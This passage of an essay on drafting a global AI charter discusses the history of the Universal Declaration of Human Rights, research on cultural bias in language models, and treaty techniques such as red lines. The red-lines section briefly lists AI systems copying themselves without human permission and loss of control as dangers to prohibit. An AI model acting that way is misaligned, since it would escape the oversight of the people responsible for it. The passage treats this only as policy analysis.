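Still, a government's bad motives do not make the critique false. Mhlambi and Anghie are not making excuses for censors, and a poor country's complaint about compliance costs is not wrong just because the Chinese government repeats it. Drafters should ask who is making a cultural objection and whether people from the same culture can safely disagree with it. An objection from an African campaign group whose local opponents can dispute it in the newspapers deserves more weight than one from a ministry that imprisons people who disagree.

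Cultures also borrow values from one another. African governments have made little use of Ubuntu in their AI plans. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) looks to a "cultural renaissance", but lists "human rights and human dignity" among its guiding principles, beside inclusion, diversity, peace and prosperity. A reader of Anghie might reply that African officials learned this language from institutions Europeans built. Even so, an outsider would be condescending to tell them that it is not really theirs.

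A value's origin does not settle whether it is sound. European powers used the campaign against the slave trade to justify taking territory in Africa, most openly at the Brussels conference of 1889–90, but banning the trade was still right. Universal values have not always come from the West. At Paris in 1919, Japan asked for a statement of racial equality, and the British and American delegations stopped it. Coeckelbergh adds that strict relativism, the view that values hold only within a culture, leaves no basis for criticism between cultures. That would include the criticism that colonialism is wrong everywhere and not only by local standards.

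Even a sound value can get into a global text unfairly. If twelve rich countries wrote a perfectly just charter and made everyone else choose between signing it and losing access to chips, the other 180 could legitimately object to the procedure because they had not freely consented. Proving that the values were correct would not answer that objection.

### What researchers have measured

Most figures on where AI ethics documents come from are some years old. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 documents and coded the principles in each. The United States and the United Kingdom had produced more than a third of them, while no African or South American country had produced one on its own. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, freedom or autonomy in 34, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six. The search covered only English and four other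 European languages, so it must have missed some Asian documents. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents and found a similar imbalance, with about two-thirds from North America and Western Europe and under 5 per cent from South America, Africa and Oceania.

Younas returned to the question in 2025 with a database of more than 100 frameworks, including several from Chinese companies. He finds the same ten or so themes across them, such as fairness, privacy, accountability and human well-being, and concludes that ethical traditions are converging. He bases this on his own reading of the database's keywords and doesn't count how often each theme appears. He also accepts that "fairness" may mean equity to one author, social harmony to another and divine justice to a third. A treaty conference could probably agree on these terms quickly, but the disagreement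 would return when an inspector had to decide whether a particular model was fair.

Governments' conduct in human-rights bodies is better evidence of what they would accept in a treaty. Every few years, UN members review one another's human-rights records and make recommendations. Dai and Lu, in *Beyond Liberal Narratives*, analysed more than 93,000 of these from 2008 to 2021. They conclude that China supports some human-rights rules more than others and is not trying to replace the system. So Chinese negotiators might well accept a charter that mentions human rights and focus on which rights it names. However, making recommendations commits a government to little, and a binding AI treaty could commit China to much more.

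The best-known study of moral differences between countries is *The Moral Machine experiment*, by Awad and colleagues (2018). It used an online game in which a driverless car's brakes had failed and players chose which of two groups it would hit. Players in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. For the 130 countries with at least 100 players, the researchers measured nine preferences, such as saving the young over the old, and used a statistical method to group countries with similar results.

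"The Moral Machine experiment" sorted countries into three clusters, Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. But people in most countries preferred to save humans over animals and more people over fewer, so the clusters differed mostly in how strong the preferences were. The clusters also didn't match civilisations in the ordinary sense, since the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one put France with much of Latin America. The participants were volunteers with internet access, and a large share were young, educated men.

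*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on trolley problems in more than 100 languages. How closely a model's choices matched human preferences varied considerably with the language of the question. An international body that tested a model only in English could therefore miss how it behaves for most of the world. A treaty could act on this finding without anyone having to decide whose morality is right.

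Other researchers have asked whose opinions the models resemble. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from two international surveys to an Anthropic model. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking in another language did not reliably make its answers more like those of that language's speakers. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as a person from a given country, the match improved for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

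*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about which answers they preferred from an AI system. Their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Part of the problem may therefore be that models offer a narrow range of answers to everyone, including the many Americans who would want something else. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2025) suggests that norms may spread more through the cheap models countries adopt than through the documents they sign, so this narrow range would matter well beyond any treaty.

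The other study, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), casts doubt on the measurements themselves. It found that a model's cultural leaning often changed when researchers asked about it differently. The format of the questions could alter the result, and a model's closeness to a culture on some issues did not predict its closeness on others. Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies, so the earlier rankings of countries may no longer hold. A charter that required models to match the values of each country's people would also be easy to evade, since a developer could look for a question format in which its model passed.

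## How the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was drafted

People who argue about whose values a global text contains usually end up discussing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948. It is the best-documented attempt to write values for the whole world. UN staff kept records of the debates, so historians can often tell who proposed a phrase, who objected and what replaced it. The Declaration did not legally bind the governments that voted for it, and they took another eighteen years to agree on treaties that would.

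### Who wrote the first draft

Eighteen states sat on the UN's Commission on Human Rights, which was chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, President Franklin Roosevelt's widow. Early in 1947 she invited its two other officers to her New York apartment to plan a draft. They were Peng-chun Chang, a Chinese philosopher and diplomat, and Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher. According to openDemocracy's *How human rights went global*, they spent much of the afternoon on philosophy. Malik argued for natural rights, which people have regardless of what their government decides, while Chang argued for a Confucian approach. According to the United Nations, Chang suggested that the UN's staff should study Confucianism before going further.

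The work then passed to John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer who ran the human rights division of the UN's permanent staff, and the drafting committee grew to eight states. EBSCO's chronology describes René Cassin, the French delegate, as the reviser of Humphrey's outline, which is more accurate than the common claim that he wrote the first draft. Humphrey recalled in his memoirs that the model texts he worked from all came from the democratic West and were nearly all in English. None of the committee's eight states was in Africa or South Asia. Chang had studied in New York under the American philosopher John Dewey, and Malik had a doctorate from Harvard.

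The editors had real influence on the Declaration, as the changes Chang and others secured in Article 1 show, though a critic could fairly call it a Western draft with a few well-travelled editors. Roth reports in *P.C. Chang and the Quest for a Global Ethic* that Humphrey called Chang a "master of compromise".

### Three changes to Article 1

In May 1948, the draft of Article 1 began "All men are born free and equal in dignity and rights", according to the United Nations' *Synopsis of the Texts of the Draft Declaration on Human Rights* (1948). The next sentence described them as "endowed by nature with reason and conscience".

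Hansa Mehta, an Indian independence campaigner and one of the few women on the Commission, objected to the phrase "all men". She warned that some governments would take it literally and exclude women. Roosevelt, the American chair and a native English speaker, had thought it obvious that "men" meant everyone. The UN's separate commission on the status of women also wanted the wording changed, and the Commission's draft of June 1948 used "all human beings".

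The word "conscience" in Article 1 was a loose translation of *ren*, the central Confucian virtue, which is usually translated as humaneness or benevolence. An early version of the article mentioned only reason, and Chang wanted to add *ren*. The written character combines "person" and "two", and Chang explained it to the committee as "two-man-mindedness". According to the University of Oxford's *Chinese have no concept of human rights*, he believed people had rights because they could sympathise with one another. His colleagues settled on "conscience", which loses most of the idea because *ren* exists between people, while a person can have a conscience alone. The Chinese version of Article 1 now in use also omits *ren* and has *liangxin*, the ordinary word for conscience.

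*The Day Confucius Went to the United Nations* also attributes the article's closing words, on acting towards one another in "a spirit of brotherhood", to Chang's proposal. That is doubtful, because Cassin had already asked people in his draft to regard each other as brothers, and fraternity is part of the French national motto.

The third change came in the autumn, in the General Assembly's Third Committee, where every UN member could debate the draft. Brazil proposed a statement that human beings are created in the image of God. Chang replied that China had a large share of the world's people and that its ideals differed from those of the Christian West. He said he had refrained from proposing Chinese ideals for the text, and he hoped other delegates would show the same restraint. Brazil withdrew its amendment. The committee also removed the words "by nature", which some delegates had understood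 as a reference to God, and did not replace them.

A Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist can therefore each accept Article 1 and explain in their own way where dignity comes from. But the neutrality is incomplete, because the preamble still calls human dignity "inherent" and rights "inalienable", words from the natural-law tradition that Malik favoured. De Baets (2026) seems about right in describing the Declaration as marked by natural law but not determined by it.

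### The survey of philosophers

While the Commission was drafting, UNESCO tried to find out whether the world's traditions shared any principles. Julian Huxley, its first director-general, hoped for a "single world culture". In March and April 1947 his staff sent 150 to 170 questionnaires to thinkers and institutions, and about sixty replied, including Mohandas Gandhi, the Indian poet Humayun Kabir and the Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu.

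Many later writers treated the survey as proof that human rights are universal. The anthropologist Mark Goodale heard this claim in 2005 from a political theorist, who had read it in a history of the Declaration by the American law professor Mary Ann Glendon. Glendon had relied on a volume of replies that UNESCO published in 1949. Goodale then searched three archives for the original papers, and The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) includes his account of what happened.

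A committee under the British historian E. H. Carr summarised the replies to UNESCO's survey. Its rapporteur was Richard McKeon, who had refused to sign the Chicago world constitution. The committee sent a report to the Commission on Human Rights in August 1947. Most members of the Commission had not known about the survey, and some were angry. At a closed session in December, the Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute the report or use it in the drafting. Schabas (2023), in *Codifying the human right to science*, calls UNESCO's contribution to the Declaration "insignificant", though he thinks it had considerable influence on the later treaties.

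The 1949 volume contained thirty of the replies. Goodale reports in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary* that he found 22 more, along with letters from people who refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. The British critic Herbert Read replied that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist "on the universal scale". Goodale concludes that the survey cannot show that human rights are universal, although he thinks it probably captured a wider range of opinion than the Commission did. Even sixty enthusiastic replies would have proved little, because UNESCO chose whom to ask and no culture had appointed anyone to speak for it.

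The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who introduced the 1949 volume, made a more modest claim. He described a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". The remark fits what had happened to Article 1 quite well. It is also an early account of what John Rawls later called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on the same rules for different deeper reasons.

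### The anthropologists' objection

Melville Herskovits, an American anthropologist, wrote what became the best-known attack on the project as a contribution to UNESCO's survey. UNESCO left it out of its book. The journal of the American Anthropological Association printed it late in 1947 as a "Statement on Human Rights". According to the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), he wrote in a personal capacity, though people later took the text for the association's official position.

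Herskovits argued that the proposed rights contained Euro-American ideas of the individual and of private property, and would end up serving empires. He wanted to protect colonised peoples and minorities, whose survival depended on respect for their whole way of life. His fear was reasonable in 1947, when several of the governments writing the Declaration still ruled colonies. But another anthropologist, Julian Steward, pointed out the next year that people could not both respect all cultures and fight those that conquered or persecuted others.

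The American Anthropological Association changed its mind half a century later. In its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which members adopted by vote, it accepted the Universal Declaration as a "base line" and asked for collective rights, development and a clean environment to be added. The change came largely from anthropologists who had worked with indigenous peoples threatened by their own governments. These peoples were among the groups Herskovits had wanted to protect, and human rights had proved useful to them. In 2020 the association still described earlier attempts to write down human rights as "culture-bound", so it has kept part of his criticism while rejecting his conclusion.

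### The right to change one's religion

The Third Committee spent 81 meetings on the draft between September and December 1948 and received 168 amendments, according to Cançado Trindade's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. One of the hardest disputes concerned what is now Article 18, on freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Malik had insisted that the article include the freedom to change one's religion. Many people in his country, Lebanon, came from families that had fled religious persecution.

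Saudi Arabia asked the committee to delete the clause. Its delegate, Jamil Baroody, a Christian born in Lebanon, argued that missionaries had often prepared the way for foreign political control and that the clause would help them. The committee kept the clause.

Egypt shared the Saudi worry but voted for the Declaration. Its delegate told the Assembly that people often changed religion under outside influence or for poor reasons, such as to get a divorce, and that the clause might encourage "the machinations of certain missions", according to the United Nations' *183rd plenary meeting* (1948). He also had reservations about the article on marriage, because Egyptian law restricted marriages between Muslim women and men of other faiths. He asked for his objections to go into the record.

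Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, defended the clause on Islamic grounds. He quoted a verse of the Quran that leaves people free to believe or disbelieve, and said that a religion that sought converts had to allow others to do the same. But he belonged to the Ahmadiyya, a movement that many Muslims consider heretical, and in 1974 Pakistan amended its constitution to declare Ahmadis non-Muslim. Another Pakistani minister might have argued differently. The three governments disagreed about what Islam required, so a chair who asked for "the Islamic position" would have had to choose one government's view.

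### The vote and the people without one

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) lists the abstainers as Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet republics of Byelorussia and Ukraine, which had their own UN seats. Honduras and Yemen did not vote. Seven of the nine members with clear Muslim majorities voted in favour.

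Saudi Arabia objected to the clause on changing religion and to the article on marriage. In May 1948, South Africa had elected a government committed to apartheid, the legal separation of races. Its delegates complained that the Declaration went far beyond basic rights, for instance by giving people a right to choose where to live. The Soviet government wanted more respect for state sovereignty and a ban on fascist propaganda.

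Yugoslavia raised the fullest philosophical objections to the draft. Its delegate, Radovanovic, told the Assembly that the text treated man as "an isolated individual" and ignored the communities he belonged to. Twenty of the 29 articles concerned civil and political rights, there was little on the material conditions people needed to enjoy them, and national minorities had no protection. Critics now make much the same complaint in the name of Asian or African traditions, but in 1948 it came from a European communist, while Syria's delegate argued that the Declaration should concern the rights of individuals, not those of society or the state.

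The more serious problem was that many peoples had no vote. Only four of the UN's 58 members were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. The rest of the continent, along with Indonesia, Malaya, Indochina and most of the Caribbean, was under colonial rule or had no seat. European governments cast votes that were supposed to cover these people, but those governments would have been the first to be embarrassed if colonial subjects had claimed the rights in the Declaration.

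The draft contained a separate article that applied the Declaration to the inhabitants of colonies. Britain proposed replacing it with more general wording, and Radovanovic objected that people under "cruel inequality" needed an explicit promise. The Assembly accepted the British amendment, which removed the separate article. The final Article 2 still rules out distinctions based on the status of a person's territory, and it explicitly mentions non-self-governing territories.

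The actions of newly independent states are some evidence that the Universal Declaration was more than a European text. In December 1960, the UN's new African and Asian members led the Assembly in adopting a declaration on independence for colonial countries, which called on all states to observe the Universal Declaration "faithfully and strictly". The vote was 89 to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The new governments could have rejected the Universal Declaration as the work of their former rulers, but they chose to use it against those rulers. Their later consent is still weaker than taking part in the drafting, because they could no longer change the text.

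### What changed when the text became binding

Some members of the drafting committee wanted a binding convention from the start. By December 1947 the Commission planned three documents: a declaration, a treaty (called a covenant), and measures to put the rights into practice. Only the declaration was ready for the 1948 session. Footage Farm's *United Nations Adopts Human Rights Declaration* describes how Herbert Evatt, the Australian president of the Assembly, told the delegates after the vote that the declaration was a first step, since it did not bind states or provide for enforcement.

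In 1952, during the Cold War, the General Assembly decided to split the single covenant into two, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights. Western governments mostly thought that courts could enforce civil and political rights, such as free speech and a fair trial, but not a right to housing or health care in the same way. The Soviet Union and many poorer countries did not want economic and social rights to rank lower. The General Assembly adopted both covenants in December 1966, and they entered into force in 1976, once each had thirty-five ratifications. They had taken almost thirty years to gain legal effect, compared with less than two years to write the non-binding Declaration.

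Delegates also changed the contents. The Declaration's right to own property is in neither covenant, because governments could not agree on when a state might take property or what it should pay. In the covenant on civil and political rights, the freedom to change one's religion became a freedom "to have or to adopt" one, after further objections from Muslim governments. Delegates added the protection for minorities that Radovanovic had found missing from the Declaration. Both covenants open with the right of all peoples to self-determination, which former colonies had fought for and the Declaration does not mention.

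The agreement of 1948 survived, but some of it depended on the Declaration not being legally binding. Maritain's condition, that nobody ask why the parties agreed on the rights, is easy to meet when a right is only listed in a document. Once a government expects to be held to that right, it wants to know how far the right extends, which is difficult to settle without discussing what the right is for.

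The United States ratified the covenant on civil and political rights in 1992, with a long list of reservations, but has never ratified the one on economic and social rights. China ratified the economic covenant in 2001 and has signed but not ratified the civil and political one. Each ratified the covenant that fits its own political tradition. If a charter for AI could be split in this way, perhaps into one treaty on safety and another on access, countries would probably again ratify only the part that suits them.

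A declaration can still have legal influence. Cançado Trindade, a former president of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, credits the Universal Declaration with inspiring more than seventy treaties, as well as many national constitutions and court decisions. He is an admirer and may exaggerate its influence, but over decades lawyers have come to regard parts of it, such as the ban on torture, as customary law.

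### The "Asian values" dispute

Debate over whose values the Declaration contained resumed after the Cold War, when Western governments began to tie aid and trade to human rights. Lee Kuan Yew, who had governed Singapore for three decades, and Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, replied that Asian societies put family, order and the community before the individual. The region's fast economic growth gave their argument some weight.

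In the spring of 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights in Vienna. They accepted that human rights are "universal in nature", but said they must be considered in light of national and regional differences and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They also objected to making aid conditional on human rights. More than a hundred Asian campaign groups held their own meeting in Bangkok and rejected the idea that culture could excuse violations, particularly of women's rights.

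In June, 171 states agreed on a text at Vienna. The negotiators kept the Bangkok phrase about national and regional particularities almost word for word, but changed its role. At Bangkok it had qualified a concession that human rights are universal. At Vienna it became the concession, and the main clause made it the duty of states to protect all human rights, whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. Both sides could quote the result, which, like the 1948 text, was not binding. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia had joined either covenant.

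The argument continued in journals. Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean diplomat, argued that the extent of rights is a product of each people's history. Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, accepted that cultures interpret rights differently but saw the appeal to Asian values as a defence of authoritarian government. Goodale observes that Neier also assumed time was on the side of human rights, a prediction that looks less safe now than it did in the 1990s.

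Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, gave the most thorough reply in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He pointed out that Asia has about 60 per cent of the world's people, and that they share no set of values that is theirs alone. He cited Ashoka, an Indian emperor of the third century BC who had edicts on tolerance carved in stone, and Akbar, who protected religious freedom in India in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still burning heretics in Europe. Confucius advised a follower to tell his prince the truth even if it gave offence. Western tradition has its own authoritarians, including Plato, and its thinkers came late to the idea that everyone should be free. Sen also found little evidence that harsh government makes economies grow faster.

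The examples of Ashoka and Akbar are the weakest part of this argument. Both emperors tolerated other beliefs by choice, and their subjects had no right they could claim against a less generous successor. The examples show that tolerance is not foreign to Asia, which is enough to answer Lee and Mahathir, but they don't show that Asia had its own idea of human rights.

Sen's better argument did not depend on ancient history. He wrote that officials have no monopoly on interpreting their country's values, and that outsiders should listen to its dissidents as well. His example in *Development as Freedom* (1999) was Aung San Suu Kyi, who had won an election in Burma. He thought she had a better claim to interpret what the Burmese wanted than the generals who had locked her up. Twenty years later, as the country's civilian leader, she defended the same army against a charge of genocide at the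 International Court of Justice.

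## Writing clauses that different traditions can accept

In 1948, delegates agreed on Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights partly by removing the words that explained where dignity comes from. Drafters have several such techniques for writing clauses that people with different beliefs can accept, and earlier treaties show roughly how each one goes wrong.

### Rules without stated reasons

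John Rawls developed his idea of an overlapping consensus for the citizens of a single democracy, who will never agree about God or the best way to live. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that they can still support the same constitution, each for reasons from their own beliefs. He contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to break it. A Catholic who thinks faith is worthless unless people choose it, by contrast, will keep defending religious freedom even after Catholics become the majority.

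In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) extended the idea to whole civilisations. He thought they could agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why the norms were right, and could protect the same norm through different institutions. One of his examples was Thailand, where the king's moral authority had helped to end military violence in 1992, a task a European might have given to a constitutional court. The same king later endorsed the leaders of the 2006 and 2014 coups, which weakens the example.

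Judges do something similar on a smaller scale, according to the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Two judges may disagree about what justifies punishment and still agree that a particular sentence is too long. When people cannot agree on an abstract principle, they move to a more specific question. People who write constitutions often do the reverse, Sunstein adds in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007). They agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" without settling what it covers.

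Specific rules are usually safer for AI than abstract phrases, which treaty drafters tend to choose when they are short of time because everyone can sign them at once. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, without needing a shared theory of human dignity.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left open even the question of who owned the land. Seven states claimed parts of the continent, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims. Under Article IV, the treaty neither strengthens nor weakens any claim. The twelve signatories could then ban military bases and open every station to inspection.

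This worked until governments needed a rule the treaty did not contain. Whether anyone could mine in Antarctica, and who would collect the royalties, depended on who owned it. Governments adopted a mining convention in 1988 after six years of talks, but Australia and France refused to ratify it and it never entered into force. In 1991 governments agreed to ban mining instead. The nuclear rule has a similar gap. Unless governments say why a human must decide, they will struggle to agree on whether the rule covers an AI system that only selects which radar warnings the president sees.

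### Bans in place of ideals

The American philosopher Michael Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989, carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant, though he and the marchers might have disagreed about how a Czech government should share out wealth. He called this shared understanding thin morality. It consists mostly of prohibitions, such as those on murder, torture and tyranny, while thick morality is everything a particular people values. Walzer thought people learn a thick morality first and notice its overlap with others in a crisis, rather than starting from the thin part and building on it. A drafter therefore cannot derive a whole charter from the overlap.

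The best-known attempt to apply this approach to AI is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025). Its signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, said that if nations cannot agree on what they want from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (HOLO, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). Supporters come from both China and the United States, the main rivals in AI, and include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Chinese developer Z.ai, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

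The organisers give examples of red lines without endorsing any specific one. Some restrict what people do with AI, such as delegating a nuclear launch to it, and others restrict what a system may do, such as copying itself without human permission. The organisers report that people at all six of their workshops, in five countries, independently raised the same six dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. This is encouraging but weak evidence of wider agreement, since people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines probably share some idea of what deserves one.

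Several of the examples depend on particular values, so they are not thin. A ban on AI influence operations against elections protects nothing in a country without elections. A ban on "manipulative interactions with minors" requires some agreement about childhood and the authority of parents. As the list gets longer, it looks more like an ordinary statement of values.

Even a short ban can fail because of how it defines the banned act. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture defines torture, roughly, as severe pain that officials inflict deliberately, but excludes pain that arises only from "lawful sanctions". Governments that flog offenders have relied on this exception. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers read the American law implementing the convention so narrowly that physical pain counted as torture only if it matched the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the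 advice two years later.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests drawing one boundary around what is clearly acceptable and another around what is clearly unacceptable, then using test cases to narrow the grey area between them. This might work for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, but it is much harder for "power-seeking", because a system may request more computing power only to finish its task.

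Negotiations can also narrow a ban until it only repeats existing law. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) included a ban on targeting civilians with such weapons, which is already illegal with any weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) attributes weak results partly to the need for consensus among 128 parties.

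The Global Call's deadline now looks unrealistic, since Guterres was still asking for safeguards in late November (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had also urged governments in September to agree on red lines (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026), but he did not think they were enough. In The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he says AI safety has to mean "actively protecting people, communities, institutions and future generations", as well as making a reliable product.

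### Common ends with national means

The European Court of Human Rights often lets governments apply the same right differently, a freedom it calls the margin of appreciation. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), it accepted the British police's seizure of a schoolbook with a chapter on sex, although an edition was on sale in Denmark. The judges found no uniform European view of morals and thought national authorities were better placed to decide what their society required, but they kept the power to review such decisions. The margin is usually wider when European states disagree and narrower when the case concerns an intimate part of someone's life. In 1981 the Court ruled against Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men, even though many people there supported it.

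The European Court of Human Rights gives governments more leeway, called the margin of appreciation, on rights that European countries disagree about. Minorities can do badly under this method, because the people whose rights are most disputed may get the least protection. In 2014 the Court let France ban full-face veils in public, although very few European countries had such a law. The method also depends on judges who can rule that a government has gone too far, so an AI charter that copied the flexibility without the court would leave each government to judge itself.

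Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, think AI governance outside the West already has common goals but different ways of reaching them, a pattern they call functional equivalence. They analysed 327 documents from APEC (a group of Pacific Rim economies), ASEAN (its counterpart in Southeast Asia), the African Union and the G20, and found that all four prioritised the same ten themes. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC uses trial schemes supervised by a regulator, while the African Union wants datasets that reflect African cultures. They also point out that these bodies use training and help from other members to secure compliance, which suits governments that would like to comply but lack the staff.

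However, documents can show that governments agree on which problems matter, but not that their methods work equally well. Governments also disagree about some goals. The African Union wants sovereignty over data to prevent "digital colonialism", while APEC wants data to cross borders freely, so a hospital cannot follow both policies with the same patient records.

Two philosophers would begin before anyone writes down the common end. Younas wants people from different traditions to construct a value such as fairness together, but does not explain what to do when their ideas of it conflict. Coeckelbergh also hopes to find common ground through dialogue, but doubts that present politics allows it. As a fallback, he offers a Hobbesian contract of minimal AI rules that states accept because the alternative is worse for all of them. That would be a truce in Rawls's sense, and would probably last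 only as long as the states feared that alternative.

### Several languages, and reservations

When a treaty is equally authentic in several languages, differences between the versions can stay hidden for decades. Article 41 of the International Court of Justice's statute lets the court indicate temporary measures that "ought to be taken" in the English text but *doivent être prises* (must be taken) in the French. The judges did not rule that these orders are binding until 2001, after the United States had executed a German citizen despite one.

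The treaty that Italy and Ethiopia signed at Wuchale in 1889 was a worse case. The Amharic version of Article 17 allowed Emperor Menelik to use the Italian government's services in dealing with other powers, but in the Italian version he agreed to use them. Italy told other European states that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Menelik renounced the treaty, and his army defeated the Italians at Adwa in 1896.

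The term "human control" carries a similar risk. The French *contrôle* and the Russian *kontrol* often mean checking or monitoring, so a government could claim to comply by having an official review the system's decisions afterwards. As with "AI safety", drafters should spell out what the term requires, in this case what the human must be able to do, such as stop the system before it acts.

Reservations let states join a treaty while openly rejecting some of its terms. The 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women has 189 parties, many of which joined with reservations. Saudi Arabia's covers any term that conflicts with Islamic law but doesn't list those terms, so nobody can tell from it what the government has promised. Several European governments objected, but Saudi Arabia remained a party. Morocco joined with reservations on nationality and marriage, and withdrew them in 2011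 after reforming its family law. Specific reservations like these can give a government time to change. Vague ones can leave a treaty with little effect, so an AI charter could list the articles open to reservation and require each state to name the law it wants to keep.

### One clause, redrafted three times

Suppose a first draft of the charter says "AI shall respect individual autonomy and democratic values". European negotiators would recognise both ideas. Autonomy is in the Council of Europe convention, and the G7 has asked developers not to build systems that undermine democratic values. The wording is technically flawed because software cannot owe a duty under a treaty, so the drafter has to say who does.

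Governments would have different political objections. Saudi Arabia's king appoints its government, so signing would amount to admitting a fault in its constitution. Chinese officials call their own system a democracy and might accept the word "democratic", but not a foreigner's judgement on whether their system lives up to it. Governments that apply religious law to marriage or conversion would object to "individual autonomy", as Egypt might have done in 1948. Some writers on Ubuntu would object to it too, though they have no sympathy for authoritarian government. The United States has rejected global governance of AI, and its companies would not want foreign regulators to decide whether a chatbot's politics are democratic.

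The three versions below are illustrations and do not come from any real negotiation. In the first, the drafter turns the sentence into a narrow prohibition:

> A clause written as a prohibition could read: "Each Party shall prohibit the use of an AI system to pose as a human being in order to obtain a person's vote, money or consent, and shall not use AI systems in this way itself."

Saudi Arabia and China could accept this clause without conceding anything about their constitutions, and an investigator could test whether a system had claimed to be human. Police forces would ask for an exception for undercover work. But the clause has lost most of its original protection. A chatbot that admits it is a machine can still manipulate a lonely user, and a government can still use AI to identify everyone at a demonstration.

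A procedural version would cover more situations:

> A clause written as a procedural duty might read, "Before a public authority acts on an AI system's assessment of a person, it shall inform that person, give the main reasons, and allow an appeal to an official who has the authority and the time to decide differently."

The words "and the time" matter. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes how Israeli operators in the Gaza war often spent only about twenty seconds on each AI-proposed target before approving a strike. Although a human made every decision, they often did little more than confirm the system's choice.

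The procedural duty does not rule out any outcome. If an authority tells a woman that the system flagged her for criticising a minister, and a second official confirms the decision, the authority has complied. The draft also leaves out companies. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out a similar gap in the draft text on autonomous weapons, which requires human judgement and control but does not clearly ban weapons that inherently lack them. Negotiators had also deleted a requirement that the weapons' effects be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. Losses like these are easy to overlook because the phrase about human control remains.

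The last version keeps the original purpose and gives up most of the duty:

> For example, a clause could state a common aim: "The Parties share the aim that people should remain able to direct their own lives and take part in public decisions. Each Party shall pursue this aim by means suited to its constitution and traditions, and shall publish a report on its measures every two years."

Only this one of the three mentions public decisions in general. A government would choose and assess its own measures, so a ministry could report its censorship filter as protection against manipulation. Critics could dispute the report, but only in countries where that is safe.

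A woman's passport application might fail because an AI system flagged her online posts. The original sentence would support her complaint, but her government would probably never have signed it. The prohibition would not help her, and the common aim would help only if her government interpreted it as covering her case. Under the procedural duty she would at least learn the reason and could appeal, though she would probably lose. A drafter could put the aim in the preamble, make the right to appeal an article and keep prohibitions for large-scale harms, but the charter would still not protect her right to criticise the minister.

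### Whether thin clauses are neutral

A critic could argue that these redrafts still contain one culture's values and only hide them better. The right of appeal assumes an individual who complains and an office that gives written reasons, which is how a modern bureaucratic state settles disputes. Villagers who settle disputes in an assembly might think this procedure leaves out everyone who matters.

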